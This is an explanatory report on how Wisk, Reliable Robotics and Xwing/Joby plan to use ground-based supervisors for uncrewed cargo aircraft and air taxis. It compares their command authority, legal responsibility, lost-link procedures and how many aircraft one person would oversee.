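# Ground Supervisors in Industry Plans for Autonomous Cargo Aircraft and Uncrewed Air Taxis

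## The aircraft, the companies and the move of the pilot's work to the ground

An uncrewed aircraft flies with no pilot on board. Small drones have done this for years, and several American companies now want to do it with aircraft large enough to carry freight between airports or passengers across a city. In their plans, automation flies the aircraft while a person on the ground supervises it from a control centre. The companies have different titles for this supervisor, including multi-vehicle supervisor, remote pilot and ground controller.

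The three most important developers for this report are Wisk, Reliable Robotics and Xwing. Wisk, of Mountain View, California, builds an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and has no pilot's seat. Reliable Robotics, also of Mountain View, automates the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that carries parcels to small airports. Xwing, a San Francisco company, fitted the Caravan with a system called Superpilot. Joby Aviation, better known for a piloted electric air taxi, bought Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024 and has flown the system since.

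### What a pilot does besides steering

Autopilots took over much of the steering long ago, but an uncrewed design also has to give each of the pilot's other jobs to a machine or to someone on the ground. Before departure, a pilot plans the route, the reserve of fuel or battery charge, and a second place to land. In flight, the pilot looks out for other aircraft, judges whether the weather ahead calls for a detour, and talks to air traffic controllers, who issue clearances (permissions to take off, climb or follow a route). When something breaks, the pilot works out what has failed and decides whether to go on, turn back or land at the nearest airfield.

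Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* divides the ground work among several people. A fleet manager handles planning before departure, scheduling and dispatch. A multi-vehicle supervisor coordinates with air traffic control, starts the flight, monitors it to the end, and can divert the aircraft if its landing site closes. A hospitality manager answers passengers' calls for help, and a ground crew helps them board and get off.

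Reliable leaves more of the pilot's old job with one person. Oxford (2026), in *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*, describes a remote pilot who is responsible for the aircraft's safety and responds to controllers' clearances and instructions. Five years earlier AIN, an aviation news service, had written of ground pilots who would "simply be available to assist when needed". These are rather different jobs, but the descriptions come from different journalists and may not reflect any change in the design. Joby's practice in 2026 is closer to Oxford's description. Case, in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*, reports that the pilot on the ground was in charge, could update the flight plan and spoke to controllers over the Caravan's ordinary radios.

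An Xwing demonstration in 2022 shows how the work was split between the aircraft and the ground. In *Human in the Loop*, Weitering describes riding in the Caravan to Yolo County Airport, which has no control tower, and then watching the same routine from Xwing's trailer beside the airfield. Superpilot taxied out, recognised the painted line where aircraft must wait, and stopped there. With no tower to clear the take-off, the ground controller, Craig Milliard, checked the local traffic and gave the go-ahead himself. Later, when another aircraft was taking off below the circling Caravan, Milliard pressed two buttons and the Caravan flew a full turn to the right to make room. Xwing said that Superpilot could detect and avoid other aircraft unaided, but during this demonstration every change to the planned path came from the ground.

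### The link, the sensors and the software

During a flight, the supervisor acts through the command-and-control (C2) link, which carries commands to the aircraft and sends its status back. According to Oxford, Reliable's link uses two satellite networks, Iridium in low orbit and Viasat in geostationary orbit, plus direct radio links to the ground around busy airports. If the whole link fails, which is known as lost link, the aircraft must follow a plan stored on board.

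Detect and avoid equipment finds other air traffic and keeps the aircraft clear of it. US rules require a pilot to "see and avoid" traffic, but these aircraft have no pilot on board to look for it. Reliable Robotics combines its own radar with ACAS X, a collision avoidance system from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and says that the combination resolves traffic conflicts by itself. Wisk's Dan Dalton argued in Aerospace America's *Wisk Aero sees flexibility in FAA language* that existing rules allow technology to do the seeing while a pilot monitors remotely. That is the company's interpretation, and the FAA has final authority over what the rules allow.

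It is hard to tell how much of the three developers' automation follows fixed rules and how much relies on models trained on data. Reliable describes an "always-on autopilot", and ACAS X picks its manoeuvres from tables that its designers computed in advance, so at least that part behaves in a fixed way. Case lists computer vision among Xwing's work. Vision systems today mostly use learned models, but recognising a line on the tarmac is a different task from deciding where to fly. In Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026), Wisk's then owner and its buyer promise to combine Wisk's technology with an AI model named ZEE, but this is a plan for a future product and tells us little about the software in Wisk's present aircraft. The difference would matter to a supervisor, who can learn from a manual what a fixed rule will do, whereas a learned model may respond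 to an unfamiliar scene in a way its makers did not foresee.

### Two kinds of approval

A company needs two FAA approvals to operate such an aircraft commercially, one for the aircraft and one for the business that flies it.

To get a type certificate from the FAA, a manufacturer must show by analysis and testing that an aircraft's design meets the safety rules. A company that alters an already certified aircraft can apply for a supplemental type certificate for the alteration. Xwing chose this route for its Caravans, while Wisk needs approval for an entirely new aircraft.

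The air carrier certificate covers the business and lets an operator carry people or freight for pay. To grant one under Part 135, the US rules for commuter and on-demand carriers, the FAA must be satisfied with the operator's staff, training and maintenance. Xwing already held a certificate in 2022 and flew 35 unmodified Caravans, with pilots in full control, on about 400 flights a week, including deliveries under a contract with UPS. Reliable also owns a cargo operator, Reliable Airlines, which has flown from Albuquerque since 2023. Neither business shows that the FAA would let the same operator fly without a pilot on board.

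The FAA accepted Reliable's certification plan in June 2023, according to the company's statement in AviationPros. Acceptance means that the regulator and the company have agreed on how the company will later prove its design safe.

### Why the companies want the pilot on the ground

When Reliable Robotics announced $160 million of new investment in April 2026, it said that one limit on aviation's growth was the difficulty of raising aircraft utilization, roughly the share of the day an aircraft spends earning revenue. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, said that automation would allow "greater levels of throughput". In its 2023 statement, the company had argued that Caravans bring next-day and same-day deliveries to places that would otherwise go without, and that remote piloting would extend the service to more of them. In the same statement, ASL Aviation Holdings, an airline group that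 works with Reliable, spoke of "cost-efficient" delivery to small areas. Daleo, in *Reliable Robotics Earns Military Airworthiness for Remotely Piloted Caravan*, gives the shortage of pilots as another reason for automation. Joby also promises low-cost access to remote and regional communities.

These are the companies' hopes, and they rest partly on the cost of a pilot. A Caravan lifts a little over 3,000 pounds, so each flight has few parcels over which to spread a pilot's pay. In an air taxi with four or five seats, the pilot also takes one that a passenger could pay for. Moving the pilot to a desk saves some idle time, because a remote pilot need not wait at a distant airfield for the return flight, but the company still pays the salary. The larger saving comes only when one person oversees several aircraft at once, so it depends on how many aircraft one person can supervise. Xwing planned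 to work this way in 2022, and Wisk plans to now. Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, reports a simulation of such an arrangement.

### Where the programmes stood in December 2026

**Wisk** began in 2019 as a joint venture of Boeing and Kitty Hawk, the aircraft company of Google co-founder Larry Page, and Boeing invested $450 million in it in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Archer Aviation to acquire Boeing’s automated air taxi effort* (2026). Boeing became the sole owner in 2023. On 1 December 2026 Archer Aviation, which develops a piloted air taxi named Midnight, finished buying Wisk and two other Boeing businesses in exchange for shares. AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026) reports that Boeing is now Archer's largest shareholder and keeps access to Wisk's autonomy technology, while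 Wisk joins Archer's air taxi and AI unit. Archer expects the technology to speed up work on Midnight and two hybrid-electric aircraft, Halo and Thunder. Given those priorities, the future of Wisk's own air taxi may be less secure than it was under Boeing.

That air taxi, the Generation 6 (Gen 6), seats up to four passengers, and Wisk has named Miami, Los Angeles and Houston as its first markets, according to Men's Gear's *Generation 6 Recent Test Flight Promises Pilot-Free Aviation*. Wisk has applied for a type certificate for it. On its first flight, in December 2025, it took off vertically, hovered and made stabilised manoeuvres. A second Gen 6 began flying in May 2026. At that point, according to Ryan's *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing*, the aircraft had not yet made the change from hovering to flight on the wing, which is the hard part of such a design. In October Wisk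 opened a landing pad at Hollister in California. Gen 6 hover tests and then more advanced manoeuvres are expected there between late 2026 and early 2028, according to a city filing cited in AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026).

Wisk also takes part in a federal trial, the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, in which companies fly new kinds of aircraft and give the FAA the data. Its Texas project starts with limited flights in dedicated areas and does not use Gen 6 until the third phase. Wisk says the flights will help the FAA close "critical regulatory gaps", including airworthiness, risk to people on the ground and pilot certification. It also says they will help define the roles of remote supervisors, which implies that the FAA has not yet settled those roles.

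**Joby** has flown the former Xwing system over the longest distances. In 2025, during the US Air Force exercise Resolute Force Pacific, its Caravan flew more than 7,000 miles autonomously in 43 hours of operation, NextGen Defense reports. The longest flight took 14 hours, and one of the control stations was in Guam, more than 3,000 miles away. In September 2026 the aircraft crossed the United States in stages during a month-long tour. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles, with supervisors up to 2,323 miles away and no control input from the safety pilot on board.

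A safety pilot sat in the cockpit on both occasions because Joby flies under an experimental certificate that requires one, according to Szondy (2026) in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*. The crossing is good evidence that the automation can taxi, fly and land at airports new to it. It is weaker evidence about supervision from the ground, because the safety pilot could still step in if the ground supervisor failed to. Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours for the system so far. Xwing's crewed Caravans made about as many flights in one week of 2022.

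**Reliable** is the only one of the three developers known to have flown a Caravan with nobody inside. In November 2023 a remote pilot supervised the aircraft from a control centre 50 miles away. The company later received US military airworthiness approval, and by April 2026 commercial and military customers had made commitments for more than 200 of its systems. Reliable said then that the FAA had accepted its means of compliance, the agreed methods for proving that it meets the agency's requirements, and that it was now delivering the proof. Under the same federal programme as Wisk, Reliable Airlines plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango in Colorado. The first demonstration took place in October 2026. The FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*.

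On the evidence up to early December 2026, none of the three companies carries paying passengers or commercial freight without a pilot on board. Wisk is at an early stage of flight testing, Joby needs its safety pilot, and Reliable's Albuquerque flights are demonstrations. Reliable said in the spring that completing the Albuquerque programme would mark the first commercial regional cargo service by a large uncrewed aircraft in the United States. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the three-year programme aims to permit some commercial services before full certification, so Reliable may be able to start that service sooner than certification would allow.

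Target dates in this industry should be treated with caution. In 2022, Xwing expected its Caravans to be certified for cargo flights without a pilot by 2024 and in service from 2025. In September 2026, the system was still flying on an experimental certificate, under another owner. Reliable promised in April 2026 to begin autonomous cargo operations within the year, and whether the October demonstration counts depends on how "operation" is defined. David Boulter, then the FAA's acting head of aviation safety, told an industry conference some years ago that the agency was looking at "2026 or 2028" for certifying remotely piloted air taxis, with autonomous ones "right behind that".

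## What the supervisor can command, and what they answer for

An airline captain has manual control, command authority and responsibility for the flight. When the person in charge is on the ground, they may have some of these without the others. Manual control means working the aircraft's controls directly, as a pilot does with a stick and pedals. Command authority is the power to give the aircraft a new instruction, such as a different landing site, and leave the automation to carry it out. Responsibility means answering for the operation and safety of the flight, to the regulator and perhaps in court.

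Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe the ground role as supervisory control, in which a person sets goals from time to time and a computer works continuously to reach them. They also cite earlier research on a difficulty with this arrangement, which is that a person who remains responsible for a machine with the authority to act has to keep watching it. Wisk, Xwing and Reliable Robotics all take manual control away from the person on the ground. Their plans differ more in which commands they leave that person and in how clearly they assign responsibility.

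### A Wisk flight from acceptance to landing

Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which draws on work by Wisk and other Boeing companies, gives the most detailed account of Wisk's supervisor. A concept of operations, or ConOps, describes how a planned system will work and who will do what. This one covers air taxi flights between about 2028 and 2032. It is a proposal to regulators and the industry, and Boeing expects some rules to change before anyone can put it into practice.

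Before each flight, the fleet manager prepares the mission intent, a full plan that covers the route, the weather, expected battery use and the places where the aircraft could land early. The supervisor reviews the plan and accepts or rejects it. A supervisor who accepts it takes legal responsibility for the flight and uploads the plan to the aircraft. The ground crew then load the passengers, finish the preflight checks and tell the supervisor that the aircraft is ready to go to the take-off pad.

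Next the supervisor asks air traffic control for a clearance that covers the whole route, and sends the aircraft a signal authorising take-off. The aircraft lifts off by itself within its time window, so the supervisor doesn't choose the exact moment. Wisk's *From Autonomy Lab to Fleet Operations* describes laboratory rehearsals of this step with simulated aircraft and live traffic data. In these, the supervisor waits for a controller's spoken release and then clicks two buttons, "liftoff" and "execute".

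The supervisor has little to command during the cruise unless the plan has to change. Boeing describes two ways to change it. Usually the fleet manager's system prepares a new mission intent, which the supervisor approves and uploads. If there is no time for that, such as when a controller tells the aircraft to turn, the supervisor can set a heading and an altitude directly, much as an airline pilot does on the autopilot panel. A supervisor who sees a hazard ahead can also move the aircraft to another route, but only one already stored in the database.

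None of these commands amounts to flying the aircraft. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* explains that the supervisor cannot take direct control and that the system has no stick or rudder pedals. Wisk argues that this frees people for rarer and more complex decisions. It also estimates that computers already perform about 93 percent of the functions on an airliner, but does not explain how it counts them.

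If the destination pad closes during the flight, the supervisor can send the aircraft to another site, and it flies there and lands by itself. If the pad is open but landing clearance does not come, the supervisor decides whether the aircraft should wait in a holding pattern, arrive later or divert. Wisk also provides a command for an immediate precautionary landing when it might be unsafe to continue.

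The onboard automation and the passengers can also set off such a change. In Boeing's plan, the automation starts most emergency procedures and notifies the supervisor, who can override them while the link works. For instance, the aircraft will divert if its projected battery charge is too low to reach the destination. It may go to another vertiport, to an emergency landing zone prepared along the route or, failing those, to a surveyed open space such as a golf course. The button passengers press to call for help can also trigger an emergency procedure. Boeing does not explain whether the supervisor has to agree before the aircraft acts on the button, which seems an important detail when the passengers are strangers to one another.

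On arrival, the supervisor checks the system one last time and has the aircraft land. The aircraft detects the touchdown and stops its motors, and the supervisor and ground crew independently check that it is disarmed. Once the mission report is in, the supervisor disconnects the command-and-control link, which ends their responsibility for the aircraft.

### Within, on and over the loop

Engineers often describe control as a loop in which a system senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts. Boeing has three terms for a person's place in relation to the loop:

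- Human-within-the-loop: the system follows a fixed sequence of tasks. A person has to start it and supervise it directly, and can interrupt it.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system selects tasks from a fixed set to reach a goal. It does not need direct supervision, but a person may intervene.
- Human-over-the-loop: the system decides its own course of action, and nobody can intervene.

The third term is an unfortunate choice, because "over" suggests someone in command when it means someone who is shut out.

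A single Wisk flight involves all three. Following the planned route is within the loop, since the supervisor starts the flight and can interrupt it. Responding to a failure is on the loop. Keeping the aircraft stable is over the loop, and few people would object to that, since an aircraft hovering on several electric motors needs corrections far faster than anyone could send them from another city. A label such as "human on the loop" is therefore not very informative when applied to a whole aircraft, because the supervisor's role differs from one function to another.

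Boeing uses these terms inconsistently. In its list of assumptions about the aircraft, the supervisor is on the loop when the aircraft manoeuvres to avoid traffic, weather or obstacles, able to intervene but not required to. In the later description of the onboard computer, the same kind of manoeuvre takes place "with MVS over-the-loop" (MVS stands for multi-vehicle supervisor), which by Boeing's definition rules out intervention. If the aircraft started to turn away from one helicopter and towards another that the supervisor could see on the screen, the supervisor could stop the turn under the first description but only watch under the second. Boeing may have had gentle early changes in mind in one place and last-second escapes in the other, but it does not draw that distinction.

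### Two cases in which the aircraft acts without approval

Boeing normally requires the supervisor to approve any change to the mission intent. It makes two exceptions.

The first is for a resolution advisory, the instruction that a collision avoidance system gives when another aircraft is dangerously close. The air taxi carries it out immediately. It may then return to its course automatically or wait for the supervisor to command the return. Leaving the supervisor out of the avoidance maneuver makes sense because a person watching several aircraft may need some seconds just to work out which one has the problem, and by then it may be too late to avoid the collision.

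The other exception is lost link, for which Boeing sets out a sequence:

1. The aircraft tries to regain the link. Meanwhile it continues on the planned route, in line with the last clearance from air traffic control.
2. If it cannot regain the link, it sets its transponder, the radio that identifies it to controllers, to code 7400. This code tells them that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its link.
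3. The supervisor contacts the controllers by a second means, checks that the aircraft is sending the code, and tells them that it is following its onboard procedures.
4. The controllers begin their own lost-link procedures. Vertiport managers help to make sure that landing sites are available along the route.

The supervisor needs a second way to reach controllers because, in some places, their voice goes through a radio on the aircraft, which they connect to over the same link. Boeing describes the supervisor as "on the loop" during the attempt to reconnect, but says supervisors cannot override an aircraft that has lost its link. So until the link returns, they can inform other people but cannot command the aircraft.

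Boeing does not regard lost link alone as a danger to life, since the aircraft can finish the flight on its own. It expects such losses to be very rare but gives no figure. A partial propulsion failure while the link is down is more worrying, because the onboard system has to run the emergency procedure and may have to pick a landing site, and nobody on the ground can correct a bad choice.

### Who kept the aircraft apart at Yolo County

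Xwing also described its supervisor as "on the loop". *Autonomous aircraft* (Paul and Murphy, 2024), an article for the company, explains that the remote supervisor has no stick or rudder controls. The supervisor monitors the flight, talks to controllers, ground crews and other aircraft, and sends instructions when necessary. Superpilot, the onboard system, handles steering, the engine, hazard avoidance, replanning and emergencies. If the link fails, the Caravan continues on its path or diverts to a second location.

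They play down the human's role more than Boeing does. They write that the aircraft "does not need a human to operate or complete a mission", and that the link is mainly valuable for flexibility and the context a person can add. The 2022 demonstration at Yolo County Airport fits this description less neatly.

At an airport without a control tower, pilots avoid each other by watching for other aircraft, announcing their positions on the radio and flying a standard circuit around the runway. Xwing's Caravan was flying this circuit when Craig Milliard, the ground controller, ordered a full right turn to make room for a departing aircraft. He told Weitering that the Caravan could not circle back across the other aircraft's departure path, and that he also had to think about the traffic behind it. Xwing had by then automated parts of the circuit, so Milliard needed only two button presses to order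 the turn.

On that occasion Milliard, who was on the ground, kept the aircraft apart, although he had no means of steering. He noticed the conflict, predicted how it would develop, and chose the manoeuvre and when to make it. Superpilot flew the turn. A safety pilot on board could have taken over but did not need to. At an airport without a tower, judging traffic and keeping clear of it is part of a pilot's job, and Milliard was still doing that part from the ground.

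Milliard commanded the turn early, partly to keep the circuit orderly. Xwing's detect and avoid equipment was built to prevent collisions and might have had no reason to act until the two aircraft were much closer, so the early turn does not show that the equipment failed. One turn on one day is also weak evidence of how often a supervisor would have to step in. But if the link had been lost at this small airport, Milliard could not have commanded the early turn, and safety would have depended on the Caravan's equipment and on the other pilot seeing the aircraft.

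Wisk would face this situation less often. Boeing plans fixed routes that keep air taxis away from other traffic, and makes air traffic control responsible for separation in controlled airspace. Supervisors would relay controllers' instructions more often than they worked out their own manoeuvres. For the longer term, Wisk and SkyGrid, an air traffic services company tied to Wisk, propose new "Automated Flight Rules" (SkyGrid, 2026). Under these rules, certified automation would normally manage conflicts between suitably equipped aircraft instead of the supervisor or a controller.

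Since Joby took over Xwing's system, the supervisor's title has changed to pilot, at least in Case's account of the flight across the United States. Case does not suggest that the pilot on the ground had gained a control stick.

### Why Reliable Robotics keeps the title of pilot

Reliable's remote pilot works in much the same way. *Flying without a pilot*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA on the company's first Caravan flight with nobody aboard, describes a control station without traditional flight-deck controls. Danah Tommalieh, a commercial pilot and engineer who helped design the station, used it to send commands and radio calls to the aircraft. Reliable's chief executive, Robert Rose, said the remote pilot has "a menu of options", most often for keeping clear of other traffic. If something strays onto the runway, for example, the pilot can order another lap of the circuit or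 a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away.

Take-off works by a similar high-level command. Rose described a button that tells the aircraft to complete its take-off sequence (Kahn, 2020, *Cessna makes history by taking off and landing with no one aboard*). The system also limits what the remote pilot can order. Rose told the business aviation association NBAA that it "refuses any flight plan that would cause you to intersect terrain". This is sensible protection against one of the most common kinds of fatal accident, and it means the system can override the pilot on at least this point.

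In practice, Reliable's menu and Wisk's list of commands are fairly similar. But Boeing says the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot", while Reliable Robotics (2021) called its approach "Pilots-in-the-loop" and said that remote pilots manage the flight plan much as an onboard pilot would. Reliable wanted to staff its control centre with people who already had pilots' credentials.

The rules are probably part of the reason for the title. According to Kahn, Reliable's founders wanted to win approval for uncrewed flights without changing any regulations, so they chose to convert an existing aircraft. Rose said of long-distance cargo flights, "I believe it can all be done within the existing regulations." Those regulations give many duties to a pilot, and a company that wants to work within them needs somebody who counts as one. Rose does not give this explanation for the title, but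 it fits his strategy.

Rose also disagrees with Boeing about what people do best. He told AOPA that automation should take care of basics such as keeping the wings level, while people are best at deciding quickly where to put an aircraft down. Boeing gives the first choice of an emergency landing site to the automation and lets the supervisor override it. The difference matters in a Caravan, which has only one engine. Rose's case is strongest for a pilot who can look out of the window. Remote pilots depend on a working link to the aircraft, and NASA points out that they cannot rely on their own view from a cockpit and will need new systems to help them decide.

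It is less clear who acts when Reliable's aircraft meets other traffic. In March 2026, Reliable Robotics said that its detect and avoid system resolves conflicts by itself. A month later, in a statement about tests for the FAA, it described the same system as an aid to "a remote pilot's responsibility" to stay well clear of traffic and avoid collisions. The tests assessed the alerts and manoeuvring guidance that the system gives to remote pilots. Both descriptions can be true if the aircraft makes the most urgent manoeuvres itself and leaves earlier ones to the pilot. But a pilot who has to act on an alert depends much more on a fast link than one who watches the aircraft act.

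The table sets the three roles side by side.

| Company | Manual control | Command authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisk | None | Accepts or rejects the plan; starts the flight; changes route, heading and altitude; orders a diversion or precautionary landing | Legal responsibility from acceptance of the plan until the supervisor drops the link after the flight, in Boeing's ConOps |
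| Xwing, now Joby | None in Xwing's design | Sends instructions in flight, such as a circling turn; Joby's ground pilot can update the flight plan | Xwing's supervisor monitors the flight, but Paul and Murphy do not assign legal responsibility; Joby's ground pilot is "in charge" |
| Reliable Robotics | None | Starts the take-off; manages the flight plan; orders a go-around or another circuit | The remote pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety |

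### Final authority without the name of pilot

Under US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break the flight rules to the extent needed to respond.

The ConOps comes very close to this. Boeing writes that a supervisor who accepts the mission intent becomes responsible for "the operation and safety of the aircraft" and has the final authority over changes to the plan and its execution. It is odd, then, that Boeing writes in the same document that the supervisor is not a remote pilot. Dan Dalton, a Wisk vice president, had earlier told Aerospace America, probably in 2022, that Wisk intended a pilot in command to supervise several vehicles. He also admitted that the company went "back and forth" between speaking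 of autonomy and of monitored flight.

The two positions can be reconciled, because "pilot in command" is a legal role and its holder does not have to be the one flying. An airline captain remains pilot in command while the first officer or the autopilot flies. A supervisor could therefore be pilot in command without piloting in the ordinary sense. Boeing may mean only this, since the reason it gives is that automation performs the piloting functions. Other parts of the ConOps support this reading. In a table comparing present and future operations, the "Pilot" row lists the multi-vehicle supervisor for 2028 to 2032. Boeing also wants its flights to satisfy the existing definition and responsibilities of a pilot.

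Another possible reading is that Wisk and Boeing want a new legal category. Boeing says that flight rules will have to change, and Wisk has described the supervisor as an entirely new role, possibly open to people who could not qualify as airline pilots. If the supervisor were not legally a pilot, section 91.3 would need a counterpart for supervisors, because a flight would still need a person in command. The FAA has not settled the matter, and Wisk hopes that its Texas trial will help settle it. When Boeing writes of accepting "legal responsibility", it is describing what it would like the law to recognise.

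Even with the full legal title, a supervisor would have less power than a captain. In an emergency, a captain can try anything the aircraft can physically do, including landing on a road or a river, while a supervisor can give only the commands that the designers provided. The heading and altitude controls in the ConOps offer some freedom, but Boeing describes them as a way to follow controllers' instructions and does not say whether a supervisor could use them to reach a landing place outside the stored options. Chancey and Politowicz compare the supervisor with the "pilot monitoring", the airline pilot who watches the flight path while a colleague flies. The comparison suits the daily work well, but a pilot monitoring who sees a serious mistake can take the controls, which a supervisor cannot do.

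### Answering for an aircraft out of reach

A common view is that people should answer only for what they can affect. That standard is hard to apply to a ground supervisor before departure and during lost link.

Under US rules, the pilot in command must determine whether the aircraft is fit for safe flight. The supervisor is not at the vertiport and cannot walk around the aircraft, so Boeing gives this decision to ground staff trained and certified to make it. The supervisor accepts legal responsibility before the ground crew complete the checks. This order looks awkward, but the supervisor still confirms that the checks are complete and can withhold the take-off signal. It would be clearer if legal responsibility began with that signal, because that is when the supervisor decides whether the aircraft takes off.

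The best defence of the arrangement is that airline captains already answer for much that they do not do or see. They rely on mechanics for the condition of the engines and on ground staff for the weight of the load. In scheduled airline service, a dispatcher shares legal responsibility with the captain for planning and releasing the flight. Collision avoidance is another precedent. Most airliners carry a system that gives the crew climb or descend commands when a collision threatens, and on some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. In all these cases the captain answers for relying on a sound process, and for acting when there are signs that it has failed.

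On this view, a supervisor could fairly answer for accepting a plan with poor landing sites, launching before the checks were complete, or being slow to warn controllers of a lost link. The argument works well for the preflight inspection, because trained people stand beside the aircraft and the supervisor can refuse to launch. However, a supervisor on the ground would miss smoke or a vibration that no sensor reports but a captain in the cockpit might notice.

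The comparison with dispatchers is of limited help to Boeing. The ConOps gives the fleet manager "the formal role of flight dispatcher", but it gives the supervisor final authority and legal responsibility. Boeing would allow operators to fly under either Part 121, the rules for scheduled airlines, or Part 135. Only Part 121 requires a dispatcher who shares responsibility, so a supervisor's share of the blame for a bad plan could depend on which certificate their employer holds. The employer would bear some responsibility in either case, because an air carrier has operational control of its flights, which the legal definition quoted by Chancey and Politowicz describes as authority over "initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight".

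Lost link is the harder case, and existing practice only partly covers it. When a crewed aircraft loses its radio, the pilot follows published rules so that controllers can predict where it will go. An uncrewed aircraft that continues on its last clearance is just as predictable. But the crewed aircraft still has a pilot who can respond if something else breaks, and who can decline to follow an automatic warning that is plainly wrong. A supervisor without a link can do neither, so if the automation picks a bad landing site, it makes more sense to hold responsible the people who designed, tested and approved the system, and the company that chose the route.

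Boeing's supervisors, by contrast, keep "supervisory responsibility" in every phase of flight, with no exception for lost link. Reliable's remote pilot could also be responsible for an aircraft they cannot command, since Oxford describes the pilot as responsible for the aircraft's safety without mentioning an exception. AIN (2025) reported that during test flights for NASA, Reliable would demonstrate its procedures for a lost link and for degraded or blocked GPS.

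## How many aircraft one supervisor is meant to oversee

The supervision ratio is the number of supervisors to aircraft. Boeing's supervisor may have to answer for three aircraft at once, a ratio of 1:3, and Wisk hopes for more later. Assigning more aircraft to each supervisor saves more in wages but leaves less attention for each flight when something goes wrong.

### The ratios the companies have stated

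The 2023 ConOps allows a supervisor up to three aircraft between 2028 and 2032. Boeing writes that the actual ratio could be 1:1, 1:2 or 1:3, depending on human factors studies, safety limits and what the regulator approves. It also requires that supervising several aircraft prove at least as safe as today's piloted flights. Boeing refers to earlier human factors studies without naming them, and does not explain why it set the limit at three.

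Boeing expects one supervisor to oversee "many aircraft" after 2032. In an earlier stage of its roadmap, supervisors oversee an "average of three". This is a looser limit than "up to three", because one supervisor could oversee five aircraft while another oversaw one.

Wisk's policy manager, David Oord, also spoke of "up to three aircraft" to NBAA, and Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Unveils Proposed Concept Of Operations* gives 2030 as the target date. Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy and airspace integration, told Aviation Week in an undated interview that he expected three aircraft per supervisor when service begins, and later five, eight, or ten or more. He gave no dates for the larger numbers, and said that technology, procedures and regulation would all limit the ratio at first. All these statements predate Archer's purchase of Wisk, and Archer may have other plans.

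Xwing planned in 2022 for each ground controller to oversee several flights. The clearest figure comes from a 2021 article by the satellite supplier Inmarsat, *Reliable and robust satcom are critical to unlocking the potential of autonomous aviation*, in which Xwing's Kallman said that many cargo operators were interested in having one pilot control "three to five" aircraft. He was describing what customers wanted, not committing Xwing to that number.

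Two other reports about Xwing are easy to misread as giving a ratio of aircraft to supervisors. Robotics and Automation News (2020) wrote that Xwing's model would triple "operator utilization", but a company can also increase utilization by removing pilots' waiting time between flights. Aviation Week's *Xwing’s Autonomous Caravan Aimed At Unmanned Regional Logistics Use* says that a remote operator could manage more than one converted Caravan, but these are the journalist's words. In the 2022 demonstration that Weitering saw, the ground controllers oversaw only one aircraft.

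Reliable Robotics describes one remote pilot supervising a flight, both in its announcement of the 2023 flight (AviationPros, *Reliable Robotics Flies Large Cargo Aircraft with No One on Board*) and in its comments to NBAA. It gives no ratio of aircraft to supervisors in either. In *Reliable Robotics Flies Uncrewed Cessna Caravan*, Royce suggests that one operator could monitor several deliveries at once, but this is an analyst's inference, not a company statement.

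Some drone operators already work at higher ratios. Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and other goods, told NBAA that one pilot may monitor up to six aircraft in the United States and more than 20 overseas. These drones operate in a much easier setting than air taxis would. Lacher (2025) explains in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* that American operations of this kind usually involve small drones in airspace where other aircraft are less likely and controllers do not routinely provide services. The drones also carry no passengers.

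| Company | Aircraft per supervisor | Period | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisk and Boeing | Up to three; one or two where conditions require | 2028–2032 | Plan in the 2023 ConOps |
| Wisk and Boeing | "Many" | After 2032 | Expectation in the 2023 ConOps |
| Wisk | Three, then five, eight, or ten or more | Three at the start of service; no dates for the rest | Lovegren's interview with Aviation Week |
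| Xwing | Three to five | None given | Cargo operators' wishes, as Kallman described them to Inmarsat |
| Reliable Robotics | No planned ratio stated; one in the 2023 flight | November 2023 | Company announcement |
| Zipline | Up to six in the US; more than 20 overseas | In use | Small delivery drones, according to NBAA |

### What 1:3 depends on

Boeing's case for 1:3 is that the flights will be predictable and each will need little work from the supervisor. It relies on several arrangements to achieve this:

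- **Fixed routes.** Air taxis keep to published routes, so conflicts with other aircraft should seldom arise.
- **Agreements with air traffic control.** Operators and local control facilities settle in advance how air taxis will space themselves along a route and merge near a vertiport. Controllers then need to step in only for exceptions.
- **Few voice calls.** One clearance covers the whole flight, and automation handles much of the routine checking in as the aircraft passes from one controller to the next.
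- **Accurate flight plans.** The plan predicts the aircraft's position and timing closely enough for software to detect a deviation and alert the supervisor. Boeing wants software to do this because "people are poor at simple monitoring functions".
- **Handoffs.** A supervisor with an emergency can transfer the other aircraft to colleagues.

These arrangements depend on one another. If a thunderstorm blocks a fixed route, controllers have to direct aircraft around it, voice calls increase, and the flight plans are no longer accurate. Boeing recognises part of this problem, saying that fewer aircraft per supervisor may help to prevent "task saturation" (more tasks than the person can handle) when controllers are giving an aircraft headings to fly. So 1:3 is a ratio for flights that go to plan, and an operator needs additional supervisors available in case of disruption.

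Two controllers may also call the same supervisor at the same time. Boeing considers this rare but normal, and insists that the supervisor will always comply with both. It suggests a button that acknowledges an instruction and carries it out, or equipment for monitoring several radio frequencies. Even with these tools, a person can hold only one conversation at a time, and Boeing says both tools still need human factors studies and operational tests.

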